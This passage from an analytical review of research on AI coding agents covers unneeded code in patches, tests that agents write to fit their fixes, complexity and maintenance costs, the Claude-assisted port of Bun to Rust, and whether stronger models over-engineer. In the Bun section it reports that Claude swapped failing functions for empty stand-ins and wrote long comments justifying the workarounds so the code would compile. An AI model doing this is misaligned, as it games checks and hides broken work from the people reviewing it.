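But a test scores well in mutation testing if it detects any change in behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted the original behaviour. In the voucher example, suppose the agent also adds a test that expects `None` for an unknown code. That test catches every bug planted in block 4, but it also fails when a developer restores the error that the shop relied on. Similar tests may be fairly common. In patches with both added tests and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code, so the unneeded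 code had led to unneeded tests.

The patches in this study had also succeeded, which biases the results in favour of the tests that came with them. *REAgent* (2026) reports worse results for tests that models write for bug reports. It counts a test script as correct only if the script reproduces the original bug and passes once the developers' fix is in place, and if its checks on existing behaviour pass both before and after the fix. When researchers simply asked a model for tests, 12.97% were correct. With REAgent, a system that improves its tests over several rounds, the averages ranged from 23.44% to 46.41%.

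These results are consistent. An agent that already has a working fix can write its tests to match what the code does, which is much easier than working out the right behaviour from a bug report. In 52.0% of the patches with tests that Goel and colleagues could trace, the agent wrote all of the surviving tests after its last needed change to the code. It saw a test fail before the fix and pass afterwards in only 8.7%. Most of the tests therefore protect the code against future changes and played little part in finding the fix.

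Tests written earlier could do more good, but also more harm. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), they can reveal edge cases and help an agent locate a fault, but a test with a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair.

GPT-6 Astra edited test files in all 400 of its successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in about 45 of 367. Both models worked on the same collection of tasks with the same agent program, so the difference reflects the models' habits more than the tasks' requirements. The projects' developers would still probably welcome many of the agents' tests, because they add tests to their own fixes. Goel and colleagues expect that reviewers would welcome them, but did not ask any.

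### A stricter check that reverses the comparison

The comparison of code necessity relies on the tasks' tests, which have limited coverage. The removal test counts 33% of the developers' own code blocks as unneeded. The average per patch is lower, at about 14%, because many patches have a single block, and that block always counts as needed. Experienced developers are unlikely to write that much needless code. More likely, a fix often covers a second function that no test calls, like `refund` in the voucher example.

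The problem is worse on SWE-bench Pro, another collection of tasks from real projects, where Goel and colleagues graded the patches of two models. The developers' patches scored only about 0.5 and the models' about 0.6. Goel and colleagues conclude that the developers' patches are a weak standard for minimal code there.

For SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues therefore added a second check on the code blocks the tests had not required. GPT-6.1 Sol reads the bug report and the change the block makes, without seeing the task's tests or the developers' fix. It then writes short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. The researchers run the scripts on three versions of the project: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the block, and one with the developers' fix. If removing the block changes the results, and the developers' version behaves like the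 full patch, they now count the block as needed.

If the shop's developers had fixed both `checkout` and `refund` but kept the error for unknown voucher codes, Block 3 would be needed, because their version would also accept a refund with a blank voucher. Block 4 would still be unneeded, since their version would raise the error. The patch's code necessity would rise from 2/4 to 3/4.

In the study, 35.5% of the 3,559 agent blocks that went through this check became needed. For another 44.6%, the developers' version behaved as if the block were absent, so the agent had changed something the developers had left alone. A further 11.5% made no difference in any script, and the rest gave mixed results or matched neither version. Of the 432 blocks written by the developers, 84% became needed.

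As a result, the comparison reverses. The last row of the table shows a more lenient rule that Goel and colleagues also tried.

| A code block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes a task test fail, or undoes behaviour that the developers' version shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes a task test fail, or changes any behaviour that the scripts detect | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

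Under the stricter rule in the middle row, twelve models score significantly below the developers and none scores above them. On patches with at least two code blocks, the agents score 11.0 points lower than the developers.

The main reason for the reversal is that the developers' fix is both the standard and one of the two sides being compared. The developers' version always matches the full patch, because the two are the same program, so a developer's block can count as unneeded only if it has no visible effect. To count as needed, an agent's block has to change behaviour in the same way the developers did. If the agent shows the customer a message about the blank voucher and the developers' version carries on silently, the agent's block may count against it even if customers would prefer the message. The last row confirms this, because its rule accepts any change in behaviour, whoever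 made it, and the developers' score stays at 0.970 while the agents' rises by more than five points.

The task tests have a bias in the other direction. Code necessity falls when a patch contains untested code, but not when it leaves something out. If no test covers refunds, an agent that fixes `checkout` with one block and forgets `refund` scores 1, while a developer who fixes both with one block each scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that around 20% of successful agent patches left out something that the human patch did, so omissions like this may account for some of the agents' 2.3-point lead.

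The task tests put an upper limit on waste, because some of the code they don't require is still useful. The stricter check is better evidence on unrequested changes, because it measures how often an agent's untested code departs from what the developers chose to do. It is also less certain, because it relies on scripts that a model wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 388 of the agents' blocks and found that 81% changed behaviour, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

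Neither check shows whether a maintainer would delete the block. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or excessive, but have no labels yet. Under every rule in the table, at least 88% of the code blocks in an average agent's patch count as needed. The claim that most of the code is needed is therefore well supported on SWE-bench Verified, but the claim that agents leave no more excess than developers is not.

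### Programs shorter than human ones

In several languages, programs that models write from scratch are not longer than people's, which suggests that models don't make everything they write more complicated. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, gave six models 1,651 problems from online programming contests and asked for complete programs in C, C++, Java, Rust and Python. They compared the cyclomatic complexity and line count of the programs that passed all the tests with those of human solutions to the same problems.

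For each problem, let *h* be the human average on one of these measures and *g* the average for the model's correct programs. If the model's programs are simpler or shorter, the score is

1 − e^(−(*h* − *g*)²/*h*),

and if they are more complex or longer, it is the same amount with a minus sign. A score of zero means no difference. If people needed 30 lines on average and the model needed 27, the score is 1 − e^(−9/30), or about 0.26.

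In Rust, every model's programs were much simpler and shorter than the human ones. The models' programs were also simpler and shorter in C++, Java and C, but by less, except that GPT-4.1-mini's C programs were similar to the human ones. In Python, one model wrote slightly simpler programs than people did, and the other five wrote programs that were at least as complex. On the easiest problems, the average score for length was 0.31, or roughly three lines in a 30-line program. The scores for the hardest problems are higher but unreliable, because most models solved only a few of them.

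Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, had earlier found a similar pattern with a different set of models. They had eleven models write 32 solutions to each of 200 problems from the contest site Codeforces. In C and C++, every model except Gemma-3-27B wrote code with lower cyclomatic complexity than the human code, while in Python every model's code had higher complexity. They averaged over all 32 solutions, including any wrong ones, and a wrong program can be simple because it ignores the difficult cases. Nogueira and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only correct programs.

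The human code in both studies is a weak standard. Programming contest judges check only the output and the time and memory used, so contestants have little reason to tidy their code. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection reflects poor coding style. Nogueira and colleagues left out extremely complex human solutions, but they think the differences between languages partly reflect who wrote the human code. They suggest that people who submit Python may take more care because it runs slowly. All the models in both studies are also well behind current ones, and four of the six in PROBE are small.

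### How short programs and large edits fit together

These findings are compatible with the large excess edits that Zhu and colleagues measured, partly because contest problems give models little reason to add defensive code. The problem statement specifies the input format and the largest values, and the prompts in PROBE repeated both. A model told that it will receive two whole numbers below a thousand has no need to check for missing values, whereas a model repairing a single function without seeing what calls it can't rule them out.

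The programming language also matters. Zhu and colleagues' main experiment and the patches Wang and colleagues studied were all in Python, the one language in which both contest studies found no general advantage for the models. The evidence that models write simpler code than people comes from other languages, which those studies of excess edits barely cover.

The measures also differ. Zhu and colleagues counted changed tokens, so a model that rewrites a whole function to fix one wrong symbol has a large excess. Under Goel and colleagues' method, the same rewrite may count as a single needed block. Averages can also hide long patches. For a typical SWE-bench Verified task, the agents changed about as many lines of code as the developers did, but Wang and colleagues found that at least 15% of patches were over one and a half times as long as the human version.

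Finally, a large edit can make a program shorter. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave six models a human solution that had already passed the contest's tests and asked them to revise it. They measured program size by Halstead volume, which depends on the number and variety of operators and operands. GPT-4.1's revised C and C++ programs had an average volume of 3,253, about 16% less than the human originals' 3,857. Yet their average similarity to the originals was only 0.53, on a scale where 1 means that two programs use the same words in the same proportions. The request invited changes, so this was not over-editing in the usual sense, but a reviewer who already trusted the original would have had to check most of the program again.

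## The view that complexity matters less when machines maintain the code

Some programmers accept that agents write needlessly complex code but doubt that it still matters much. They argue that people valued simple code because human reading time is scarce. Someone has to read a program before reviewing or changing it, and a tangled program takes longer to read. Agents can read thousands of lines in seconds and rewrite them for a few dollars. If agents do most of the maintenance, complexity that a person would find ugly should do little harm.

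Programmers often describe the burden of maintaining flawed code as technical debt. Ward Cunningham coined the term in 1992, comparing code that is not quite right to a loan, with the extra work on every later change as the interest. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research from 2019 that found developers waste an average of 23% of their time on such debt. The argument is that machines lower the interest rate by making extra code easier to maintain as well as to write.

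The view that complexity matters less when agents maintain the code holds only if complexity adds little to the agents' costs and mistakes. Cheap agents are not enough, because an agent might maintain a simple program for one dollar and a complex one for five, or read the complex one at little expense and then break it.

An OpenAI developer who uses the pseudonym roon comes close to this view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own AI-generated code*, he expects many developers to admit soon that they no longer fully understand the code they submit. He thinks this will cause failures that are harder to debug than usual, but that people will still get them fixed. In its article on George Hotz, The Decoder adds that roon expects some mistakes to take down entire systems and developers to stop reviewing code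 by hand. So he accepts that complexity will cause problems, but predicts that they will be bearable.

The web developer Nolan Lawson writes in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* that some people hold a stronger version of this view. They assume that agents will one day manage any old system so easily that nobody will have to worry about quality or complexity. Lawson thinks they may be right, but he won't bet on it because he hasn't seen it yet.

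### The Bun port

The best example of cheap rewriting is Bun, a tool that runs, tests and bundles JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner reports that Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year, with no fixes or new features in the meantime. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost at roughly $165,000, or about 31 cents per original line.

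Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. One instance of Claude translated each file, two more looked for bugs, and a fourth fixed them. None of the code worked at this stage. Once it was ready to compile, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 instances fixed in parallel. Others then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

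The work had several false starts. Some instances ran version-control commands that interfered with each other's work. When Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the instructions and left the code to Claude.

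Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version is in real use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices.

The port is strong evidence that agents can replace code cheaply when tests already specify its behaviour. Bun's test suite had a million assertions and was written in TypeScript, so it could check the Rust version as well as the Zig one. The design was also settled, because Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation, partly so that his team could still maintain it, and left the tidying for later. The agents therefore never had to maintain a large design of their own.

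Sumner's reason for porting Bun also counts against the view. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, even though the team tested it around the clock. Sumner could have kept fixing these bugs one at a time, which agents make easier, but he chose to remove the manual memory handling that caused many of them.

### Agents that extend their own programs

A more direct test is to have agents keep adding features to programs they designed themselves. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 36 problems of this kind, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the previous conversation. The specification covers only the program's required inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent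 never sees the tests.

One of the problems, `code_search`, is a tool for finding pieces of code:

| Checkpoint | What the agent has to add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders that match any expression |
| 4 | Add rules that select parts of the code, and fix matches automatically |
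| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its program can pass checkpoint 1 but then faces large rewrites at checkpoints 2 and 5. Orlanski and colleagues contrast this with an extensible interface that makes new languages easy to add. But the specification at checkpoint 1 mentions only Python, so building that interface then would be a guess, which the principle "you aren't gonna need it" rules out. An agent can still start simply and do well if it reorganises the code when the specification adds a second language.

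### How SlopCodeBench measures the code

Orlanski and colleagues use two measures, which they calculate separately from the tests. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. Each function *f* has a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Then

erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions.

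Suppose a small search tool has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `print_match` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only `find_matches` is above the limit, so the erosion is 72/94, or about 0.77. If a programmer split `find_matches` into three functions with complexities of 5, 5 and 4, the erosion would fall to zero, although the program would make the same decisions. The erosion would also fall to zero if `find_matches` had two fewer decisions, so the score can change sharply in a small program.

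Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If 20 lines in a 100-line program match a pattern, 15 are duplicates and 5 are both, the verbosity is (20 + 15 − 5)/100 = 0.30. Some of the patterns are a matter of taste. Orlanski and colleagues give the example of a variable that the program uses only once, but a well-chosen name can make a long expression easier to read.

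### Results and the comparison with human code

No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 29 out of 196. To pass a checkpoint, a program has to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can spoil all the later results. Without the earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%. (Press accounts such as TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describe an older version with 20 problems and 93 checkpoints, where the best result was 17.2%.)

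From the start of a problem to the end, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times, and the average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python projects from GitHub, taking up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each. They compared these with the agents' code:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
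| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the humans' code. Human projects with under 100 GitHub stars had almost the same averages as those with over 10,000, so the gap isn't merely due to popular projects being unusually tidy.

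The comparison still has weaknesses. Human programmers did not attempt the 36 problems, and a new command-line tool may naturally have more of its logic in one place than an established library does. A checkpoint also adds a whole set of features, while a commit may change only a few lines, so the figures for growth are less reliable than those for the level.

High verbosity doesn't always mean a project is in trouble. Hugging Face's Transformers, a major machine-learning library, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. Its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models, so much of the code repeats.

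### Whether complexity caused the failures

As the agents' programs became more complex, costs rose and results got worse, but this doesn't show that complexity was the cause. The programs also grew because they had to do more. Later checkpoints may be harder, and an agent that starts each one without memory of the previous one has more code to read every time.

Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well several properties of a program predict what happens at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

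| Property of the program | Correlation with tests passed next | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is almost no help in predicting whether the agent will pass the next tests. The strongest of eight other versions of the measure reached only −0.136. Program length is a better predictor, especially of cost. This fits the idea that agents cope fairly well with tangled functions, but that every line they read adds to the cost.

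A weak correlation can also hide a real effect. An agent that implements more of the specification may pass more tests while packing more branches into one function, which would partly mask any harm the added complexity does. The figure for length also doesn't separate needless lines from lines the new features required. SlopCodeBench is good evidence that agents' code deteriorates as they extend it, but only weak evidence that this deterioration makes them fail.

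### Needless code and missing structure

High erosion is mostly a sign of under-design. In one solution to `code_search`, a single function handled every kind of rule and had reached 117 lines by the last checkpoint. It needed more structure, such as a separate function for each kind of rule.

The same program can have both faults. In a problem called `forge`, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used `argparse`, Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint the function had 240 lines, and its cyclomatic complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had dropped `argparse` and wrote a pair of branches for each option by hand, roughly like this:

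```python
if word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The program repeats this pattern for seven options. `argparse` already accepts both ways of writing an option, so the agent probably didn't need to write this code by hand. If it had a reason to, it should have put the pattern in one helper function and called it seven times, which would have kept the code short.

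Duplication accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Between the start and end of a problem, the amount of duplicated code rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns, such as needless checks and wrappers, rose by only 0.3%. The agents' code got worse mainly because they copied code and failed to reorganise it.

Lawson describes something similar in his own work, where he sometimes has an agent repeatedly review a program and fix the problems it finds. He says this can work but tends to produce what he calls epicycles. Ancient astronomers made their predictions more accurate by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which also made their model more complicated. Putting the sun at the centre made the model much simpler, but someone had to think of it first. In Lawson's experience, agents will "happily build one epicycle per bug" but are bad at finding simplifications like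 this.

For example, if a web shop crashes on blank voucher codes, an agent might add separate checks to the checkout page, refunds and gift cards. Treating a blank code as "no voucher" when the customer submits the form would fix all three bugs with one check. Lawson therefore still asks how to make the code simpler, and whether a basic flaw is causing a group of bugs.

He has also seen agents succeed without much attention to design. When he had one build a browser database interface, it could work through an excellent public test suite until it passed nearly all the tests. Bun had the same advantage, but he points out that most companies have no comparable test suite for their own code.

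### Experiments that change the code and keep the task

To settle the question, researchers would need two versions of the same program that behave identically, one simple and one needlessly complex. The same agents would then make the same long series of changes to both. If the agents succeeded equally often and at equal cost on both versions, complexity would matter little to them.

Trivedi and Schmitt ran a shorter experiment of this kind in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). They built clean and messy versions of six programs. An agent degraded three clean programs by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code, and it tidied three messy ones. They used tests to check that both versions of each program behaved alike. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

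The agent passed 91.3% of the tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, so the mess made no real difference to its success. On clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and revisited already-edited files 34% less often. If a task costs two dollars and the price is proportional to the number of tokens, that saves about 15 cents. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose analyser defined "clean" in the experiment. The company would benefit from a large effect, so the lack of one in the pass rate is more convincing.

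The average saving was small, but results varied widely between tasks. On clean code, the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens when a task involved several modules. It read 1.8% more when the work was concentrated in one dense part of the program, probably because the tidying had spread the logic over more functions. In one case, an agent had replaced two very large functions with short ones that called named helpers, and the agent doing the task then read 35% fewer tokens. In another, the tidying added helpers around the original logic without simplifying it, and the task took 8% more tokens. Single-task figures are noisy, but this last result is what one would expect if needless structure makes more work for machines too.

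In five of the six pairs, cognitive complexity per thousand lines differed by less than a factor of two between the messy and clean versions. In the sixth, it was more than six times as high in the messy version, and the agent read 29% fewer tokens when working on the clean one. One pair isn't enough to establish a pattern, but the 7% average may understate the effect of serious complexity.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) links the maintainability of code to models' mistakes as well as to costs. When models reorganised existing code, they broke its behaviour less often if it had a high CodeHealth score, which measures how easy code is for people to maintain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same trend as smaller models but broke less code overall. However, the study compares different pieces of code, so models may have broken low-scoring code more often because it performed more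 difficult tasks.

None of these experiments tests what happens when agents build on code written by other agents. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this using 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The study covered five agent programs and two models, giving 1,996 pairs of attempts.

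The agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own changes than from the developers'. But in about two-thirds of cases, the agents' changes already failed tests from an earlier task. Pan and colleagues then compared only cases where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the new task. In those cases, the agents succeeded 57.0% of the time from their own code and 54.3% from the developers'. The difference of 2.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1, so agents had little or no disadvantage from working on agent-written code. When both attempts succeeded, the agents used about the same number of tokens.

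This is the best support for the machine-maintenance view, because it suggests that agents burden later work mainly with bugs rather than complexity. The first task in one sequence was to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developer defined a replacement for an outdated function once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the calls inside the function that the task used. The agent later solved another task when it started from the developer's version, but failed when it started from its own.

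The agent sometimes failed when it started from its own code but succeeded when it started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues found no clear link between these failures and the size or complexity of the agent's earlier change, but there were only 36 such failures, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The opposite cases, in which the agent succeeded only from its own code, were more common when its earlier change was simpler.

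*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It also compares how well agents build on agent-written and human-written code, using chains of two pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and reports a maintenance burden that compounds as agents reuse or extend the code. Pan and colleagues' overall result is similar until they remove the cases with inherited test failures. Both studies use short chains. Pan and colleagues' agents inherited at most two earlier changes, and the typical developer's change was 17 lines long, which is too little to show a burden that builds up over dozens of changes.

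## Whether more capable models over-engineer more

Whether over-engineering grows or fades as models improve affects how much code reviewers will have to cut with each new release. The answer depends on what "more capable" means. A model can be larger, spend more effort on reasoning, solve more tasks or be more recent, and these don't always go together. In tests by Zhu, Lim and Kan, the 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repaired 77.2% of the faulty functions, while the 30-billion-parameter version repaired 81.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 repaired slightly fewer than the older V3.

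### Larger models

In *AI-Generated Smells* (2026), Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby claim that models write more bloated and more tightly coupled code as they become more capable. They call this the "Reasoning-Complexity Trade-off". They gave five models 90 programming contest problems and searched the Python solutions for code smells, which are features of working code that suggest a design problem. The claim rests mainly on one smell, the overlong function:

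| Author of the code | Parameters | Long functions, plain prompt | Long functions, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 16 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 billion | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 5 | 8 |
| Human contestants | | 1 | 1 |

These counts are weak evidence of a trend. Llama is the second largest of the four models with a known size, yet it wrote no long functions. The only comparison within a family is between the two Qwen models, and the difference between 7 and 11 over 90 problems could easily be chance. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby report no significance test for it.

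The code smell counts also include wrong solutions. When a problem was too hard for every model, the larger ones still wrote long functions full of edge cases, while the smaller ones tended to give short, inadequate answers. A low count can therefore mean that a model barely attempted the problem. A long function is also more often a sign of under-design than over-engineering. The detailed prompt may even have encouraged long functions, since it included an instruction to put the core logic inside a single method.

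The paper's other main claim is that code volume is a "near-perfect predictor" of structural decay. The researchers used MetaGPT, a system in which several instances of a model play roles such as architect and engineer. It built five applications, each from four increasingly demanding descriptions. The number of lines in a project had a rank correlation of 0.94 with its number of architectural smells, such as badly arranged dependencies between modules. The correlation was 0.59 for class-level smells and 0.53 for those inside functions.

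One model, the large Qwen, wrote all 20 projects, so this result can't show what happens as models become more capable. It also compares total smells, which can rise with project length even when the number of smells per line stays the same. For example, a 1,000-line project with five smells and a 3,000-line project with fifteen both have five smells per 1,000 lines.

Zhu, Lim and Kan test the effect of size more cleanly with the Qwen2.5-Coder series, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally repaired more functions, but their edits didn't steadily shrink. The average excess edit distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. When the prompts left out the visible tests, it rose from 0.135 to 0.155 between the same two models, and from 0.159 to 0.220 between the small and large Qwen3-Coder models.

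On real Java bugs, however, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters had a smaller excess than one with 4 billion (0.105 compared with 0.114), and it repaired twice as many bugs. Size therefore seems to have at most a modest effect. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5's excess was about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger gap than any of those between model sizes.

### More reasoning

Zhu, Lim and Kan ran many models both with and without extended reasoning. Their results contain 20 such pairs, and reasoning lowered the average excess in 12 of them and raised it in eight. These six show the range:

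| Model | Excess edit distance, less reasoning | More reasoning | Added cognitive complexity, less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.265 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.395 | 1.56 | 2.31 |

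The averages cover only repairs that passed, and a model may pass different tasks when it reasons more. For some pairs, the researchers therefore also compared only the tasks that both versions solved. On those tasks, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models, with Claude Opus 4.7 a narrow exception, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all added more complexity when they reasoned more, so the effect may depend on how a developer trains its models.

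This experiment tests the effect of a setting, not of reasoning length. Kadam (2026), who reviewed 628 studies in *Beyond Passing Tests*, knows of no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

### Models that solve more tasks

On small repairs, the models that solve more tasks edit less. If we split the 50 configurations that Zhu, Lim and Kan tested in half by pass rate, the better half has an average excess of 0.127 and the worse half 0.263. Added cognitive complexity averages 0.37 in the better half and 1.21 in the worse half. OpenAI's models made unusually large edits, but without them the average excess is still 0.12 in the better half and 0.23 in the worse half.

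Part of this link may exist because smaller edits lead to higher scores. A model that rewrites a whole function to fix one symbol has more chances to break something. When the researchers asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Programs written from scratch show a different pattern. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models 4,442 Java assignments and checked the results with SonarQube, an analyser that their employer, SonarSource, sells. Dividing their totals by the number of assignments gives:

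| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code per task | Cyclomatic complexity per task | Issues per task | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 18.4 | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 12.5 | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 10.0 | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 8.5 | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 4.2 | 0.88 | 32.4 |

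Sabra and colleagues report "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Their published figures don't quite test this, because they calculated "issues per passing task" by dividing the issues in all of a model's solutions, including the failed ones, by an estimated number of passes. When we divide by the number of assignments instead, the models with higher pass rates have more issues, and the two rankings match exactly. The ranking is exactly reversed for issues per thousand lines of code. The stronger models had more issues in total because they wrote much more code.

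Claude Sonnet 4's code also had different types of issue from OpenCoder-8B's, with less unneeded code but more excessive complexity. Multiplying the published shares by the totals gives about 1,530 cases of dead, unused or redundant code for OpenCoder-8B and about 990 for Claude Sonnet 4, even though Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as many lines. OpenCoder-8B had about 100 warnings about excessive complexity, and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 280.

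This isn't enough to show that it over-engineered. Many of the weaker models' short programs may simply be incomplete, and one of the three sources of assignments had no tests to check whether they were. All five models are also old now.

Kadam is more favourable to current models, reporting that maintainability and security rise with capability across thirteen of them, though efficiency doesn't. This contradicts any claim that code generally gets worse as models improve. But Kadam's idea of maintainability covers naming, structure, complexity, code smells, style and documentation, so a model with clearer names and better documentation could score higher and still add a check that can never be triggered. Kadam also warns that language models judging readability tend to favour longer answers, so their scores may not penalise needless length.

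The best evidence from real projects comes from Goel and colleagues, who measured code necessity by removing one block of code at a time. On SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation between models' resolve rates and code necessity was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.05). Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%, but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23.

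On DeepSWE, where most tasks ask for new features, models that solved more tasks left a larger share of code that no test required. Across 17 models, the correlation between tasks solved and the share of code that tests did require was −0.59. Better models also solve harder tasks, which might call for more untested code, but this explains little of the correlation, which was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved.

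Better models might also implement parts of a request that the tests don't check. The developers' own patches on DeepSWE have a code necessity of only 0.785, which suggests that the tests miss much useful code. The −0.59 is therefore good evidence that stronger models write more untested code on feature tasks, but weaker evidence that they over-engineer more.

SlopCodeBench tests agents that repeatedly extend their own programs. GPT-5.5 passed the most checkpoints and had the lowest structural erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32). But the rank correlation between checkpoints passed and erosion, calculated from the results Orlanski and colleagues published for all 15 models, is weak, at about −0.24. Without GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 it is about 0.13, so the apparent link between capability and lower erosion comes from two models by one developer.

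### Newer models

Wang and colleagues show that agents' patches have remained longer than the developers' even though success rates on SWE-bench Verified are now high. Better scores have not removed the extra length, but this alone doesn't mean that patches have grown. The record of individual developers is mixed. These are the average excess edit distances from Zhu, Lim and Kan for successive releases with little or no reasoning:

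| Releases, oldest first | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4, 4.6 | 0.278, 0.151, 0.101 |
| GLM 4.5, 5, 5.1 | 0.188, 0.097, 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 0.310, 0.397, 0.327, 0.299 |
| DeepSeek V3, V3.1, V3.2 | 0.201, 0.235, 0.275 |

Claude Sonnet's edits became much smaller and DeepSeek's became larger, while OpenAI's ended roughly where they began. In SlopCodeBench, OpenAI's models improved with almost every release and Anthropic's did not:

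| Releases, oldest first | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 9.7%, 11.2%, 10.7%, 14.8% | 0.73, 0.64, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.33, 0.32 |
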